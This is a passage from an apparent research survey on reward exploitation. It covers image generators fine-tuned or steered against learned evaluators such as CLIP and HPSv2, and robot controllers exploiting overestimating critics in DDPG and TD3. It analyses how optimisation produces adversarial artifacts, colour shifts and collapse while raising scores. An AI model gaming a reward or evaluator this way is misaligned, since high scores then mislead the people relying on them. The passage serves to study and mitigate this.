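Keeping the evaluator fixed and changing what the optimiser can adjust directly tests the effect of reach. Fort and Whitaker (2025) did this in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* with CLIP, which can score how well a picture matches a text description. Optimising the 150,528 pixel values directly gave noise-like patterns with no recognisable content. Averaging over three CLIP models and over randomly shifted and noisy copies of the picture added some structure, but the result was still incoherent. They then kept the averaging and built the picture as a sum of layers, ranging from a single pixel stretched over the whole image to a full-resolution layer. Optimising all the layers together produced natural-looking pictures that matched the description.

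The layers change the strengths $\sigma_i$ but not the reachable dimension, because the full-resolution layer can already make any picture. With just two layers in one colour, a single stretched pixel and the full 224 by 224 grid, brightening the whole picture has a squared strength of 50,177. The stretched pixel contributes 50,176 of this because it moves all 50,176 values together, and the grid contributes 1. A fine checkerboard has a squared strength of 1, because only the grid can produce it. Fort and Whitaker used plain gradient steps, which therefore heavily favour coarse changes. Their comparison relies on looking at example pictures, but it shows that the number of reachable directions can matter less than which ones are easy to reach. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) adopts the same method because optimising free pixels tends to produce patterns that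 exploit one model's quirks and transfer poorly to other models.

Having few latent numbers does not prevent exploitation either. In *FuseDream*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) first raised a picture's CLIP score by changing its pixels so slightly that it looked almost identical. They then started from a picture of a dog and optimised only BigGAN's latent numbers to raise the score for the text "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture still showed a dog, with slightly different colours. In the version of BigGAN that Wang and Ponce measured, ten directions account for 99 percent of the squared strength, so this exploitation probably didn't need many dimensions.

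Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by changing only the evaluator. They averaged the CLIP score over copies of the picture with random shifts, sizes, colours and missing patches. Optimising this average turned the dog into a white cat, and the ordinary CLIP score rose by about as much as before. The same generator could therefore produce either a real improvement or an exploit, with similar scores. This is a single example, but it shows that the premise about reach can hold while the outcome depends on the evaluator.

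Diffusion models give similar results when the optimiser adjusts only the starting noise. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) reports that optimised noise made Stable Diffusion produce pictures that fooled a detector of AI-generated images. For the prompt "photo of a cat", the average CLIP score was 28.18 with optimised noise and 28.05 with random noise, so the pictures matched the prompt about equally well. All of them were AI-generated, so any fall in the detector's score was an error.

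*ReNO* (2024) uses the same approach to improve pictures, optimising the starting noise against a differentiable reward while the generator's weights stay fixed. According to *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), both this method and the weight training of Clark and colleagues suffer from reward hacking. *MIRA* (2025) finds that optimising the noise often gives high-scoring pictures with too much contrast and unnatural colours. Keeping the noise close to its starting point does not reliably prevent this, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different picture, which means that some of the strengths $\sigma_i$ in the derivation are very large.

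Clark and colleagues compared their trained generators with DOODL, a method that optimises the starting noise separately for each picture. Their best generator scored higher on the Human Preference Score v2, so a generator with shared weights can raise a score further than an optimiser with thousands of free numbers per picture. However, the two methods use computing time very differently, and the scores alone do not show how much of the gain was exploitation.

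When a search has no gradient, limiting the pictures it can produce can even speed up exploitation. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved pictures by random mutation and kept those to which AlexNet gave the highest confidence for some class. In one version, mutations changed the 196,608 pixel values independently. In the other, they changed a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position and so tends to produce regular patterns. Median confidence was 21.59 percent after 20,000 generations of mutating pixels independently. With the small network, it reached 88.11 percent after 5,000 generations, mostly with pictures that people could not recognise as the class.

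A likely reason is that independent changes to pixels mostly cancel, as random signs do in a linear model, while a mutation of the small network changes pixels across the whole picture together. By following the gradient, Nguyen and colleagues reached 99.99 percent confidence even when each pixel could vary freely. On MNIST, whose pictures have only 784 pixels, both versions of the evolutionary search reached a median of 99.99 percent within 200 generations.

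Exploits found through a generator may also be harder to detect with a second evaluator. *Latent Magic* (2023) found that adversarial pictures made in a latent space fooled other classifiers more often than those from standard pixel attacks. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) applies this idea to Stable Diffusion's latent, relying on the decoder to keep the changes within the structure it has learned. If evaluators share errors as these classifiers do, checking against other evaluators, as Kim and Sim do, would miss some of the exploitation.

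### Counting dimensions for controllers

In any one state, a controller with thousands of weights can normally move all its torques independently, so its reachable dimension equals its output dimension, which is 3 for Hopper and 17 for Humanoid. An image generator loses most of its output dimensions to the decoder. Counting only reachable dimensions, the $\sqrt{k}$ rule reduces the advantage of a Stable Diffusion picture over a Hopper action from a factor of about 500 to at most about 74.

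The controller chooses a new action in every state, so an episode of 1,000 steps contains 3,000 torques for Hopper and 17,000 for Humanoid. However, the critic scores each state's torques separately, and *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2014) shows that the deterministic policy gradient is an average over states. If a sign step of $\varepsilon$ changes the torques in all 1,000 Hopper states, the average score of a linear critic rises by about $0.8\,\varepsilon\sqrt{3}$, the same as for one state. The score of a single linear evaluator of all 3,000 torques, with weights scaled to that size, would rise about 32 times as much. The relevant count is therefore the number of action values in one call to the critic, which is higher for controllers that output several future actions at once.

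A controller uses the same weights in every state, which limits how closely it can fit its actions to the critic's errors in each one. A linear controller for Hopper has 36 weights, including one constant for each torque, so it can move the 3,000 torques of an episode in at most 36 independent ways. A network with two hidden layers of 256 units has about 70,000 weights, enough in principle to adjust every action separately, although similar states will still tend to receive similar changes.

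Actions also determine which states come next. Over many steps, the controller can bring the robot into positions and speeds that are rare in the critic's training data, where the critic may be wrong even if each torque is ordinary. The gradient at a single state doesn't account for this because it treats the state as fixed. Counting three dimensions per call therefore understates how many of the critic's inputs a controller can eventually move to unfamiliar values.

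## Image generators trained through a reward model

Image generators have some of the largest outputs of any models trained along a reward gradient, and researchers have often found them exploiting their evaluators. Most of the failures are fine patterns spread over many pixels, broad shifts in colour or style, or a loss of variety. The linear argument predicts the fine patterns best, although it predicts changes too small to see, and most of the reported changes are visible. It doesn't predict the loss of variety, which can happen even with a perfect evaluator.

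### From the score back to the weights

Clark and colleagues call their method Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT). In each of Stable Diffusion's 50 rounds of noise removal, the same network turns a noisy latent $x_t$ into a slightly cleaner one, $x_{t-1} = f_\theta(x_t)$, until the decoder expands the last one, $x_0$, into a picture. Because the weights $\theta$ act in every round, the derivative of $x_0$ with respect to them has one term per round:

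$$\frac{d x_0}{d\theta} = \sum_{t=1}^{50} \frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial f_\theta(x_t)}{\partial \theta}.$$

In each term, the second factor describes how the weights change the result of that round, and the first describes how this change carries through the remaining rounds. Computing the whole sum takes a lot of memory, so Clark and colleagues store only the latent that enters each round and recompute the rest during the backward pass.

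A shorter version, DRaFT-K, keeps only the terms for the last K rounds and treats the latent that enters them as fixed. The gradient is then no longer exact, but training works better with it. The table gives average scores on Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2) after 10,000 training steps.

| Rounds the gradient passes through | Average HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.270 |
| 50 | 0.303 |
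| 30 | 0.312 |
| 10 | 0.343 |
| 5 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.347 |

This is probably because the first factor is a product of one matrix per remaining round, and long products can become very large. Clark and colleagues found that the gradient's length exploded as K grew. Clipping the gradient to a very small length helped a lot with 50 rounds but made almost no difference with one.

The gradient for K above 30 is also nearly perpendicular to the gradient for K = 1, so the two versions update the weights in almost unrelated directions and may exploit different errors in the same evaluator.

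Training through the last round still affects the earlier ones, because all rounds share the same weights. When Clark and colleagues used the trained weights only for the final rounds of noise removal, they needed at least 10 to 20 of those rounds to change the pictures substantially.

### A comparison of optimisers

DDPO generates images with some randomness, scores them, and makes the random choices that led to high scores more likely, without using the reward gradient. DRaFT raised aesthetic scores more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 scored images.

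That 2023 comparison was between two optimisers, using the same generator, evaluator and 45 animal prompts. Output dimension did not vary, so the factor of 200 would be evidence about dimension only if someone measured it at several picture sizes and found that it grew with size.

The advantage also depends on the methods compared. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024), another method that does not use reward gradients converged in about 1,000 steps, while DRaFT took about 4,000.

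Much of a fast rise in the score may also be specific to the evaluator used in training. When Clark and colleagues trained on PickScore, another evaluator of human preferences, the HPSv2 score rose by 0.018. When they trained on HPSv2 itself, it rose by 0.077. The difference could come from errors in HPSv2 or from real preferences that PickScore misses, and these scores aren't enough to separate the two.

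### Loss of variety

Clark and colleagues see the collapse into near-copies in their aesthetic training runs as a sign of deficiencies in the evaluator. To prevent it, they first randomly switched off up to 95 percent of the aesthetic predictor's parts during training, but the pictures still collapsed. They then rewarded differences between pictures in the same batch, which increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and could make the pictures overly stylised.

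Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that the evaluator is not to blame. For a given prompt, training maximises the average score of the pictures that the generator makes, and no average can exceed the highest score of a single picture:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[r(x)] \le \max_x r(x).$$

If one picture has the highest score, the generator maximizes its average score only by making that picture every time. Suppose an evaluator correctly gives one picture 8 points and another 7.9. A generator that makes each half the time averages 7.95, so it can raise its average by dropping the second picture, even though people like it almost as much. Randomly switching off parts of the evaluator doesn't prevent this, because the average over all the random versions is another evaluator with its own highest-scoring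 picture.

This kind of collapse isn't exploitation, since it can happen without any error in the scores. If people also want variety, the goal is incomplete, as with the JPEG score that ignored octopus anatomy. The proof holds for any output dimension, so it gives no reason to expect collapse only in large outputs. It also describes only the best possible solution, not how fast training reaches it.

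A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions of pictures. As Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, the best solution then makes each picture with a probability proportional to

$$p_{\text{original}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the original model makes the two example pictures equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained model makes the better one about 73 percent of the time rather than always.

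Jena and colleagues instead target the early rounds of noise removal, where variety arises. They found that these rounds determine what kind of picture emerges and later rounds add detail, so their method starts with the original model and gradually shifts to the trained one. In a user study, this improved both variety and quality compared with DRaFT alone.

### Fine patterns

In their experiment that most resembles an ordinary adversarial attack, Clark and colleagues trained the generator to make an image classifier, ResNet-50, label other animals as cats. The animals took on visible cat-like textures, although the linear explanation suggests that adding a pattern too faint to see would be an easy way to change the label. Clark and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies heavily on texture.

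The texture covers many pixels, but it is not a sum of imperceptible changes. A linear score can't reward texture in general. If adding faint stripes raises a linear score, adding the same stripes with light and dark swapped lowers it by the same amount, although the picture looks just as striped. An evaluator that rewards both patterns must be nonlinear over changes of that size.

Jacq, Couairon and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation*, found artifacts that look more adversarial. They started from a model that generates 512 by 512 pixel pictures in two steps, working directly on the pixels without a decoder. CLIP, the evaluator, scored how well each picture matched the word "red", "Picasso" or "watercolor". When the gradient passed through only the last step, the content stayed the same, but the pictures became less sharp and gained red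 shadows, cubic shapes and patchy textures. Jacq and colleagues describe these as adversarial artifacts that exploit CLIP's features.

Training through the last round changed only fine detail here, whereas in Clark and colleagues' experiments it also changed the overall style. The number of rounds may explain the difference. Small changes to the shared weights can build up over 50 rounds, while a two-round model has only one earlier round in which to change the content.

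*Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* similarly describes overly detailed pictures with high-frequency noise after training with DRaFT and ReFL, which both use the reward gradient. High-frequency noise changes quickly from one pixel to the next.

We would expect following a linear evaluator to produce irregular noise if its weights vary randomly between neighbouring pixels. Visible noise is consistent with this, because training can keep strengthening a pattern that was invisible at first. To test whether small changes caused the early rise in the score, researchers would need to measure the pictures before the pattern became visible.

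*Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) trained the generator SANA-Sprint directly on an evaluator's score, which introduced drastic artifacts that raised the score substantially. The generator's result on GenEval, a separate test of whether pictures show what the prompt asks for, fell from 0.70 to 0.67 with one round of noise removal and from 0.73 to 0.62 with four. The paper's own method, HyperNoise, leaves the generator unchanged and trains a small network to adjust the starting noise, which raised the GenEval results to 0.75 and 0.77, respectively.

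*Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) blocks fine patterns by searching only over coarse features of the starting noise. According to its analysis, coarse features affect the finished picture much more than fine ones. The paper attributes its good results to this restriction and reports that gradient-following methods often exploit high-frequency artifacts until textures collapse.

### Colour and style

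A generator that is prevented from making fine patterns can still raise the score in other ways. When Jacq and colleagues passed the gradient through both rounds of their two-round model, the word "red" led the generator to colour everything red. HyperNoise, which they say can make only coarse changes, turned pictures blue for "Picasso" and white for "watercolor". All these runs used the same evaluator, starting model and output dimension, so the differences come from the changes each method can easily make, as the Jacobian account of reachable changes would suggest.

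A colour shift also adds up small changes over many pixels, so it can look like the linear effect. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) includes an example in which the score really is linear. The researchers took FLUX.1-dev, an image generator with 12 billion weights, and steered it while it was making a picture, without training it, towards a high value of

$$r(x) = \bar{x}_{\text{blue}} - \bar{x}_{\text{red}} - \bar{x}_{\text{green}},$$

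where each term is the average of one colour over the whole picture. A sign step of 0.01 raises the blue average by 0.01 and lowers the other two by 0.01, a gain of 0.03 at any picture size. The weight on each pixel shrinks as fast as the number of pixels grows, as with average pooling, so larger pictures offer no extra gain. Raising the score substantially takes a visible tint.

A learned evaluator that favours vivid colours could behave in much the same way. Its score may keep rising after people would find the colours too strong. This error is more likely than one along a low-variance direction, because ordinary pictures differ a lot in overall colour. It would also fit Clark and colleagues' finding that HPSv2 encourages more colourful but less photorealistic pictures.

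Steering a generator toward even a linear score can change what the picture shows. *Are we really tilting?* also rewarded brightness inside a circle at the top right of the picture and darkness outside it, which is a simple sum over pixels. Without a safeguard, steering raised this score by removing a welder from the scene. This wasn't exploitation, because the formula was correct.

Jacq and colleagues' method is meant to allow both coarse and fine changes. It adds a random amount of noise to a finished picture, removes it in one round and scores the result. A penalty keeps the model's predictions close to those of a frozen copy. The method gave better combinations of score and picture quality than DRaFT or HyperNoise at both 64 and 512 pixels per side. Comparing the two sizes doesn't isolate the effect of dimension, however, because the small pictures took eight rounds of noise removal and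 the large ones took two.

### Reward sharpness

Kim and Sim looked for a property of the evaluator that would reveal exploitation during training. They define the sharpness of a score as the largest fall that a small change to the picture can cause, averaged over many pictures:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, r(x) - \min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} r(x + \delta) \Big].$$

Sharpness is estimated by moving each picture a distance $\rho$ directly against the reward gradient and measuring how much the reward falls. For a linear evaluator, the reward falls by exactly $\rho$ times the Euclidean length of the gradient. In the worked example with random weights, that length is about 1 at every output size, so sharpness would not grow with dimension.

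Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and tracked HPSv2's sharpness alongside two other preference scores. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, so both scores tended to be lower when sharpness was higher. This doesn't show that sharpness causes bad pictures, because sharpness and the scores could both have changed as training went on. But HPSv2 stayed fixed during training, and a linear evaluator has the same sharpness everywhere. HPSv2's slope must therefore have varied across the pictures the generator made, which limits how far the linearity premise can hold.

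Their remedy leaves the evaluator unchanged. At each training step, they alter the picture and the generator's weights slightly in directions that lower the score, then follow the reward gradient computed at that point. This is meant to favour pictures that still score well after small changes. The table gives results for two methods of training on HPSv2. AlignProp is a variant of DRaFT that passes the gradient through a random number of rounds.

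| Training of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRaFT with the remedy | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with the remedy | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

AlignProp alone raised the HPSv2.1 score but lowered PickScore, a sign of exploitation. With the remedy, all three scores rose. Seventeen people also compared the pictures in a small study, which Kim and Sim treat only as supporting evidence.

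Changing the picture before computing the gradient, which is half of the remedy, was enough to raise AlignProp's HPSv2.1 score to 30.98. This suggests that the evaluator's curvature matters, because a linear evaluator would have the same gradient before and after the change. But the best step length was 0.01, which changes each number in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels by only about 0.00001 on average, hundreds of times less than the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store. Some of the improvement may therefore have another cause, such as steadier training, since AlignProp often passes the gradient through dozens of rounds.

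### Training without the reward gradient

All three kinds of failure also appear when training uses only the reward model's scores, so exploitation does not depend on following the reward gradient. Many developers now train this way with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several pictures for each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

- **Fine patterns:** *GARDO* reports that GRPO training of FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 added unnecessary details to pictures.
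- **Colour and style:** In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), the HPSv2 score kept rising while picture quality collapsed at around step 160, with severe oversaturation. Training on another evaluator, UnifiedReward, led to an unnaturally dark style.
- **Loss of variety:** Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained with another reinforcement learning algorithm and saw pictures collapse to recurring styles, colours and templates.

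Some failures don't fit these groups well. Hong and colleagues found duplicated limbs and merged objects under every evaluator they used to train Janus-Pro. Training on an object detector also produced simpler scenes centred on the objects. In a test with 202 pairs of clean and defective pictures, the best existing evaluator, ImageReward, scored the clean picture higher in 133 pairs, while an evaluator they built to detect such defects did so in 161. Duplicated limbs and merged objects are structural errors that could occur simply because the other evaluators do little to discourage them.

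A search based on scores has no direct way to find a precise pattern of tiny changes, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel in a linear evaluator. It can still find evaluator errors that show up in ordinary differences between pictures. If the more saturated picture in a group usually scores higher, training will increase saturation.

*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes research which found that too much randomness during generation leaves noise in the picture, and that evaluators can mistake this noise for fine texture. Random noise would not raise a linear score on average, so this error must be nonlinear. *ConsistentRFT* (2026) controls what training changes by varying when noise is added. Noise throughout generation directs training towards fine detail, while noise only at the start directs it towards coarse features.

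GRPO can amplify small errors in the scores. It usually divides the differences between scores in a group by the group's standard deviation. Four pictures that score 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.283 therefore give as strong a training signal as four with gaps ten times larger. *Pref-GRPO* attributes the large updates produced by tiny, unreliable differences to this step. The paper notes that HPSv2, whose scores varied less within a group, led to failure earlier than UnifiedReward.

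A KL penalty slows exploitation but may not change the kind of failure that results. Liang and colleagues compared runs with and without the penalty and found similar failures once the runs reached similar scores. They had more success training on several evaluators at once, which delayed the failures but did not prevent them.

Pictures can degrade even when training uses no evaluator. Han and colleagues studied FlowDPO, which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected pictures. They treat the pictures the original model can make as a smooth surface in the space of all pictures. They prove that a small enough training step moves a picture off this surface whenever the resulting change has a component perpendicular to the surface. FlowDPO is prone to this because it also pushes the model away from the rejected pictures. Adding a term that keeps the model close to the preferred pictures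 raised the result on a toy problem from 0.629 to 0.899.

The reward gradient could still make exploitation worse. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* suggests that it does, because people preferred pictures from its own method, which doesn't use the gradient. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) make a closer comparison in *FAIL*. They trained FLUX.1-dev with and without the gradient on the same frozen evaluator, HPSv3, a newer model of human preferences. UniGen-Bench and DPG-Bench measure how well pictures follow their prompts.

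| Training of FLUX.1-dev | HPSv3 | UniGen-Bench | DPG-Bench | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.71 | 51.84 | 76.74 | 3.30 |
| Imitation of 13,000 example pictures | 9.28 | 58.22 | 80.34 | 3.31 |
| HPSv3, with the reward gradient | 12.21 | 58.50 | 82.15 | 3.43 |
| HPSv3, scores only | 12.56 | 61.27 | 84.11 | 3.45 |

Training on scores alone did better than training with the gradient on every measure, including HPSv3 and prompt-following. But the run with the gradient did not fall below the original model on any measure, so the benchmarks don't show that the pictures got worse overall. Ma and colleagues call the result reward hacking because the run followed prompts less well than their own method, which learns from example pictures without HPSv3.

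The order reversed with a weaker evaluator, which Ma and colleagues fitted to their 13,000 examples. After 50 steps of training on it, the UniGen-Bench result was 59.76 with the gradient, slightly better than simple imitation, but had already fallen to 55.81 with scores only. The result with the gradient fell to 57.97 by step 400.

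## Controllers trained through a critic

Controllers can exploit a critic even though they output only a handful of torques. Researchers have measured critics that clearly overestimate the returns of robots with three and six torques. Critics learn partly from their own predictions, which can turn a small error into a large one regardless of how many numbers the controller outputs.

### How a controller follows its critic

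*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) studied Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that trains a controller through a critic. As the robot moves, DDPG stores each time step as a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. After every new step, the paper's version draws 100 stored steps at random and uses them to update the controller and critic networks.

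The critic $Q$ comes first. A stored step contains the reward for one moment only, so the algorithm has to estimate the rest of the return. It moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q'(s', \pi'(s')).$$

Here $Q'$ and $\pi'$ are target networks, which are more slowly updated copies of the critic and the controller. The discount factor $\gamma$, set to 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Researchers call this method bootstrapping because the critic's own prediction is part of its training target.

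The algorithm then updates the controller with the deterministic policy gradient, which carries the critic's gradient back through the torques to the controller's weights. It takes the critic's gradient at the action the controller would choose now, not at the stored action, so the robot may never have tried the action being evaluated in that state.

### Why the critic overestimates

Fujimoto and colleagues proved that such updates lead to overestimates under certain conditions. They compare two small steps of equal length from the same controller. One follows the learned critic and gives the controller $\pi_{\text{approx}}$. The other follows the true return $Q^\pi$, which nobody knows during training, and gives $\pi_{\text{true}}$. Averaged over states,

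$$Q(\pi_{\text{approx}}) \;\ge\; Q(\pi_{\text{true}}) \;\ge\; Q^\pi(\pi_{\text{true}}) \;\ge\; Q^\pi(\pi_{\text{approx}}).$$

The first inequality holds because the gradient is the direction of fastest increase, so no other step of the same length raises the predicted return more. The last holds for the same reason, applied to the true return. The middle one is an assumption that the critic does not, on average, underestimate the return of $\pi_{\text{true}}$. Together they imply that the critic's prediction for the new controller is at least as high as that controller's true return. If the steps can differ in length, the proof needs a stricter assumption, that the critic is right on average for all controllers along the first part of the path towards $\pi_{\text{true}}$.

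Suppose that in some state Hopper's true return depends only on the thigh torque and has the gradient (1, 0, 0), while the critic's gradient is (1, 0.5, 0). A step of length 0.1 along the critic's gradient changes the torques by about (0.089, 0.045, 0). The predicted return rises by 0.112, but the true return rises by only 0.089. One wrong entry in the critic's gradient is enough to cause this gap, and the proof does not depend on the number of torques.

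The proof allows the overestimate to be tiny, or even zero, so Fujimoto and colleagues also measured it. They trained DDPG for a million time steps on Hopper and on Walker2d, a two-legged robot with six torques. During training, they compared the critic's average prediction over 10,000 states with the current controller's actual discounted returns over 1,000 episodes. The critic clearly overestimated the returns for both robots. Two robots are too few to reveal a trend with dimension, but they show that a critic can badly overestimate a controller's returns even when the controller has very few outputs.

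### Taking the lower of two predictions

A second critic can check the first only if the two make different errors. Fujimoto and colleagues first used the target network as the second critic, but it was too similar to the main critic to help much. They then trained two critics, each with its own controller, and used each critic's predictions to compute the other's training targets. This reduced the overestimates but did not eliminate them, because the critics still learned from the same stored steps and from each other.

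Their own method, Clipped Double Q-learning, puts the lower of two predictions into the target:

$$y = r + \gamma \min\big(Q'_1(s', \pi'(s')),\; Q'_2(s', \pi'(s'))\big).$$

Taking the minimum of the critics' predictions may underestimate the returns of some actions. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this the safer error, because a controller avoids actions with low predicted returns and so does not spread the mistake. The minimum also lowers predictions most where the critics disagree most, which favours states where the predictions are more reliable.

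The full algorithm, TD3, also adds random noise to the target actions and updates the controller half as often as the critics. The table shows average returns at the end of training, with and without the double critic.

| Robot | Torques | TD3 | TD3 without the double critic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 3,305 | 1,837 | −44% |
| Walker2d | 6 | 4,565 | 2,579 | −43% |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 9,533 | 9,793 | +3% |
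| Ant | 8 | 4,185 | 850 | −80% |

Removing the double critic reduced return the most for Ant, which has the most torques, and this is consistent with the dimension argument. But it cut Walker2d's return by almost half and slightly raised HalfCheetah's, though both robots have six torques. Differences between the robots and their tasks can therefore easily hide or imitate an effect of dimension.

### Actions outside the data

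A controller can also exploit its critic by choosing actions unlike those in the data, as with Hopper's narrow band of torques. *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (Im, Kolobov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with actions of only two numbers. The reward is concentrated in one corner of the action space, and a penalty keeps the controller close to the recorded actions. A strong penalty makes the controller too cautious, so it mostly copies the data, while a weak one lets it choose actions outside the data.

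Errors can also lie very close to recorded actions. Fujimoto and colleagues warn that a controller can overfit to narrow peaks in the critic's predictions. The noise in TD3's targets is meant to flatten these peaks. Its standard deviation is 0.2 per torque, so a much narrower peak has little effect on the average target. Without the noise, Hopper's return fell from 3,305 to 2,393, while Ant's barely changed, from 4,185 to 4,155. If narrow peaks were the reason, they did more harm to Hopper, which has fewer torques than Ant.

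### How an overestimate grows

Bootstrapping passes an overestimate back from each state to the one before it. Suppose that in every state, following the critic adds $b$ to the overestimate, on top of the error already in the training target. If $E$ is the total overestimate once it has settled, then

$$E = b + \gamma E, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E = \frac{b}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the total is 100 times $b$. By comparison, going from Hopper's three torques to Humanoid's 17 multiplies the gain from a sign step on a linear critic by only about 2.4.

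Random errors grow much less because they partly cancel. Song, Park and Lee (2026), in *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning*, prove under simplifying assumptions that if each update adds a random error with mean zero, the expected squared error eventually reaches at most $1/(1-\gamma^2)$ times that of a single update. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the typical error is at most about seven times that of one update. The hundredfold growth requires errors that mostly have the same sign, and choosing actions by their predicted return produces such errors. For example, if ten actions are equally good but their predicted returns contain random errors, the action with the highest prediction is usually overestimated.

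An experiment on Hopper supports this explanation. Fujimoto and colleagues varied how quickly the target networks followed the main ones, both with a fixed controller and with one that kept training on the critic. With the fixed controller, the predictions settled similarly at every speed. With the learning controller, fast-changing targets made the predictions diverge. The critic's errors grew out of control only when the controller could learn from them, even though it had just three torques to adjust.

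### Limits on actions and new data

Torque limits cap how much a controller can gain from a linear critic, but they do not limit the critic's predictions, because bootstrapping can keep raising the predicted return of an action well within the allowed range. Fujimoto and colleagues also keep the noisy actions in TD3's targets within these limits, so the critic never learns from its predictions for impossible actions.

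New data can also limit exploitation. When a robot tries an action that the critic overrates, the lower-than-expected reward and the next state enter the stored data, and later updates lower the critic's prediction. The critic may never correct its prediction for an underrated action, because the controller rarely tries it.

But the correction can be slow. In the experiments of Fujimoto and colleagues, the store held the robot's entire history, so recent steps made up a shrinking share of each batch. The target for a new step also includes a prediction for the next state, and that prediction may be too high. DDPG collected new data throughout its million steps on Hopper and Walker2d, but its critic still overestimated. In offline reinforcement learning, the controller trains only on recorded data, so this correction never happens.

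### Robots with more torques

Controllers often do worse on robots with many torques, which may be due to exploitation but may also be because good actions become harder to find. If each torque has five possible settings, a humanoid robot with 21 torques has about 477 trillion possible actions. *Q-Learning in Enormous Action Spaces via Amortized Approximate Maximization* (Van de Wiele, Warde-Farley and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of searching for the action with the highest predicted return. The paper's method, amortised Q-learning, trains a network to propose promising actions. It learned to control the humanoid about as well as D3PG, a method that follows the critic's gradient. Two fixed search procedures, one of which took the best of a random sample, largely failed.

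A search that misses the best actions also tends to miss the critic's largest errors, so this failure is not a sign of exploitation. For a linear critic with random weights and 21 torques, the best allowed action scores about 6 standard deviations above the average, while the best of 500 random actions scores about 3 above it. A better search could therefore increase exploitation. Van de Wiele and colleagues raise this possibility for a maze task with 3,528 possible actions, where an agent using their approximate search earned more reward than one that searched every action. They suggest that the approximate search may have caused less overestimation, or that its randomness may have helped the agent explore, and leave the question to future research.

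Critics may also be harder to train when actions consist of many numbers. Otto, Becker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Efficient Off-Policy Learning for High-Dimensional Action Spaces* that learning a value for every combination of state and action takes too much data. Their method, Vlearn, uses a critic that scores only the state. Stored actions still affect training, each weighted according to how likely the current controller is to choose it. The critic has no gradient with respect to the action, so the controller cannot exploit it in the usual way. Instead, training makes actions more likely if they led to a better result than the critic predicted.

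Otto and colleagues compared Vlearn with soft actor-critic (SAC), which follows the gradient of an action-scoring critic while keeping its actions partly random:

| Robot | Torques or muscles | Vlearn compared with SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker2d | 3 and 6 | about equal |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | worse |
| Ant | 8 | slightly better |
| Humanoid | 17 | return 25% higher |
| Dog | 38 | learned reliably, while SAC was unstable |
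| MyoHand | 39 | better overall, but not the best method on every task |

Vlearn's advantage broadly grows with dimension. More exploitation could produce this pattern, but so could a critic that learns too slowly. MPO, another method with an action-scoring critic, also failed on the dog even though it does not follow the critic's gradient, which suggests the gradient was not the only problem. Vlearn also limits how far the controller can change in each update, and it could not learn to control Ant when the researchers replaced this limit with a simpler one.

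Otto and colleagues did not measure overestimation. They note that it is not a direct problem for critics that score only states, yet using two critics also improved Vlearn's returns, perhaps by making training more stable. Some of the benefit of TD3's double critic may likewise be unrelated to overestimation.

In *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error*, Kobayashi (2026) added joints to two simulated robots. Ant went from 8 torques to 12, and Swimmer, a chain of segments, went from 2 to 14. Of the three methods tested, only max-min entropy (MME), a variant of SAC, used an action-scoring critic. It achieved the best single results on Ant but was highly unstable. Kobayashi's method, which scores states and reduces the influence of unusually large errors, was stable on both robots and did best on Swimmer.

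Kobayashi suggests that MME was unstable because its critic easily produces wrong gradients for some actions. This resembles exploitation, but the experiment did not measure overestimation or include the original robots for comparison. Extra joints also make a body harder to control, which could explain the instability too. In another of Kobayashi's experiments, this time with noisy rewards, MME failed completely on a lunar lander with two action dimensions and a walking robot with four. Kobayashi gives the same explanation for that failure. If this explanation is correct, wrong gradients can cause failure even with few action dimensions.

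### Action chunks

Some controllers plan a sequence of $h$ actions at once, which multiplies their output dimension by $h$. A chunked critic scores the whole sequence from one starting state. With 25 actions per chunk, Hopper's output grows from 3 numbers to 75 and Humanoid's from 17 to 425.

Researchers use chunked critics mainly to reduce the errors that come from bootstrapping. The target contains the recorded rewards for all $h$ steps and only then a prediction:

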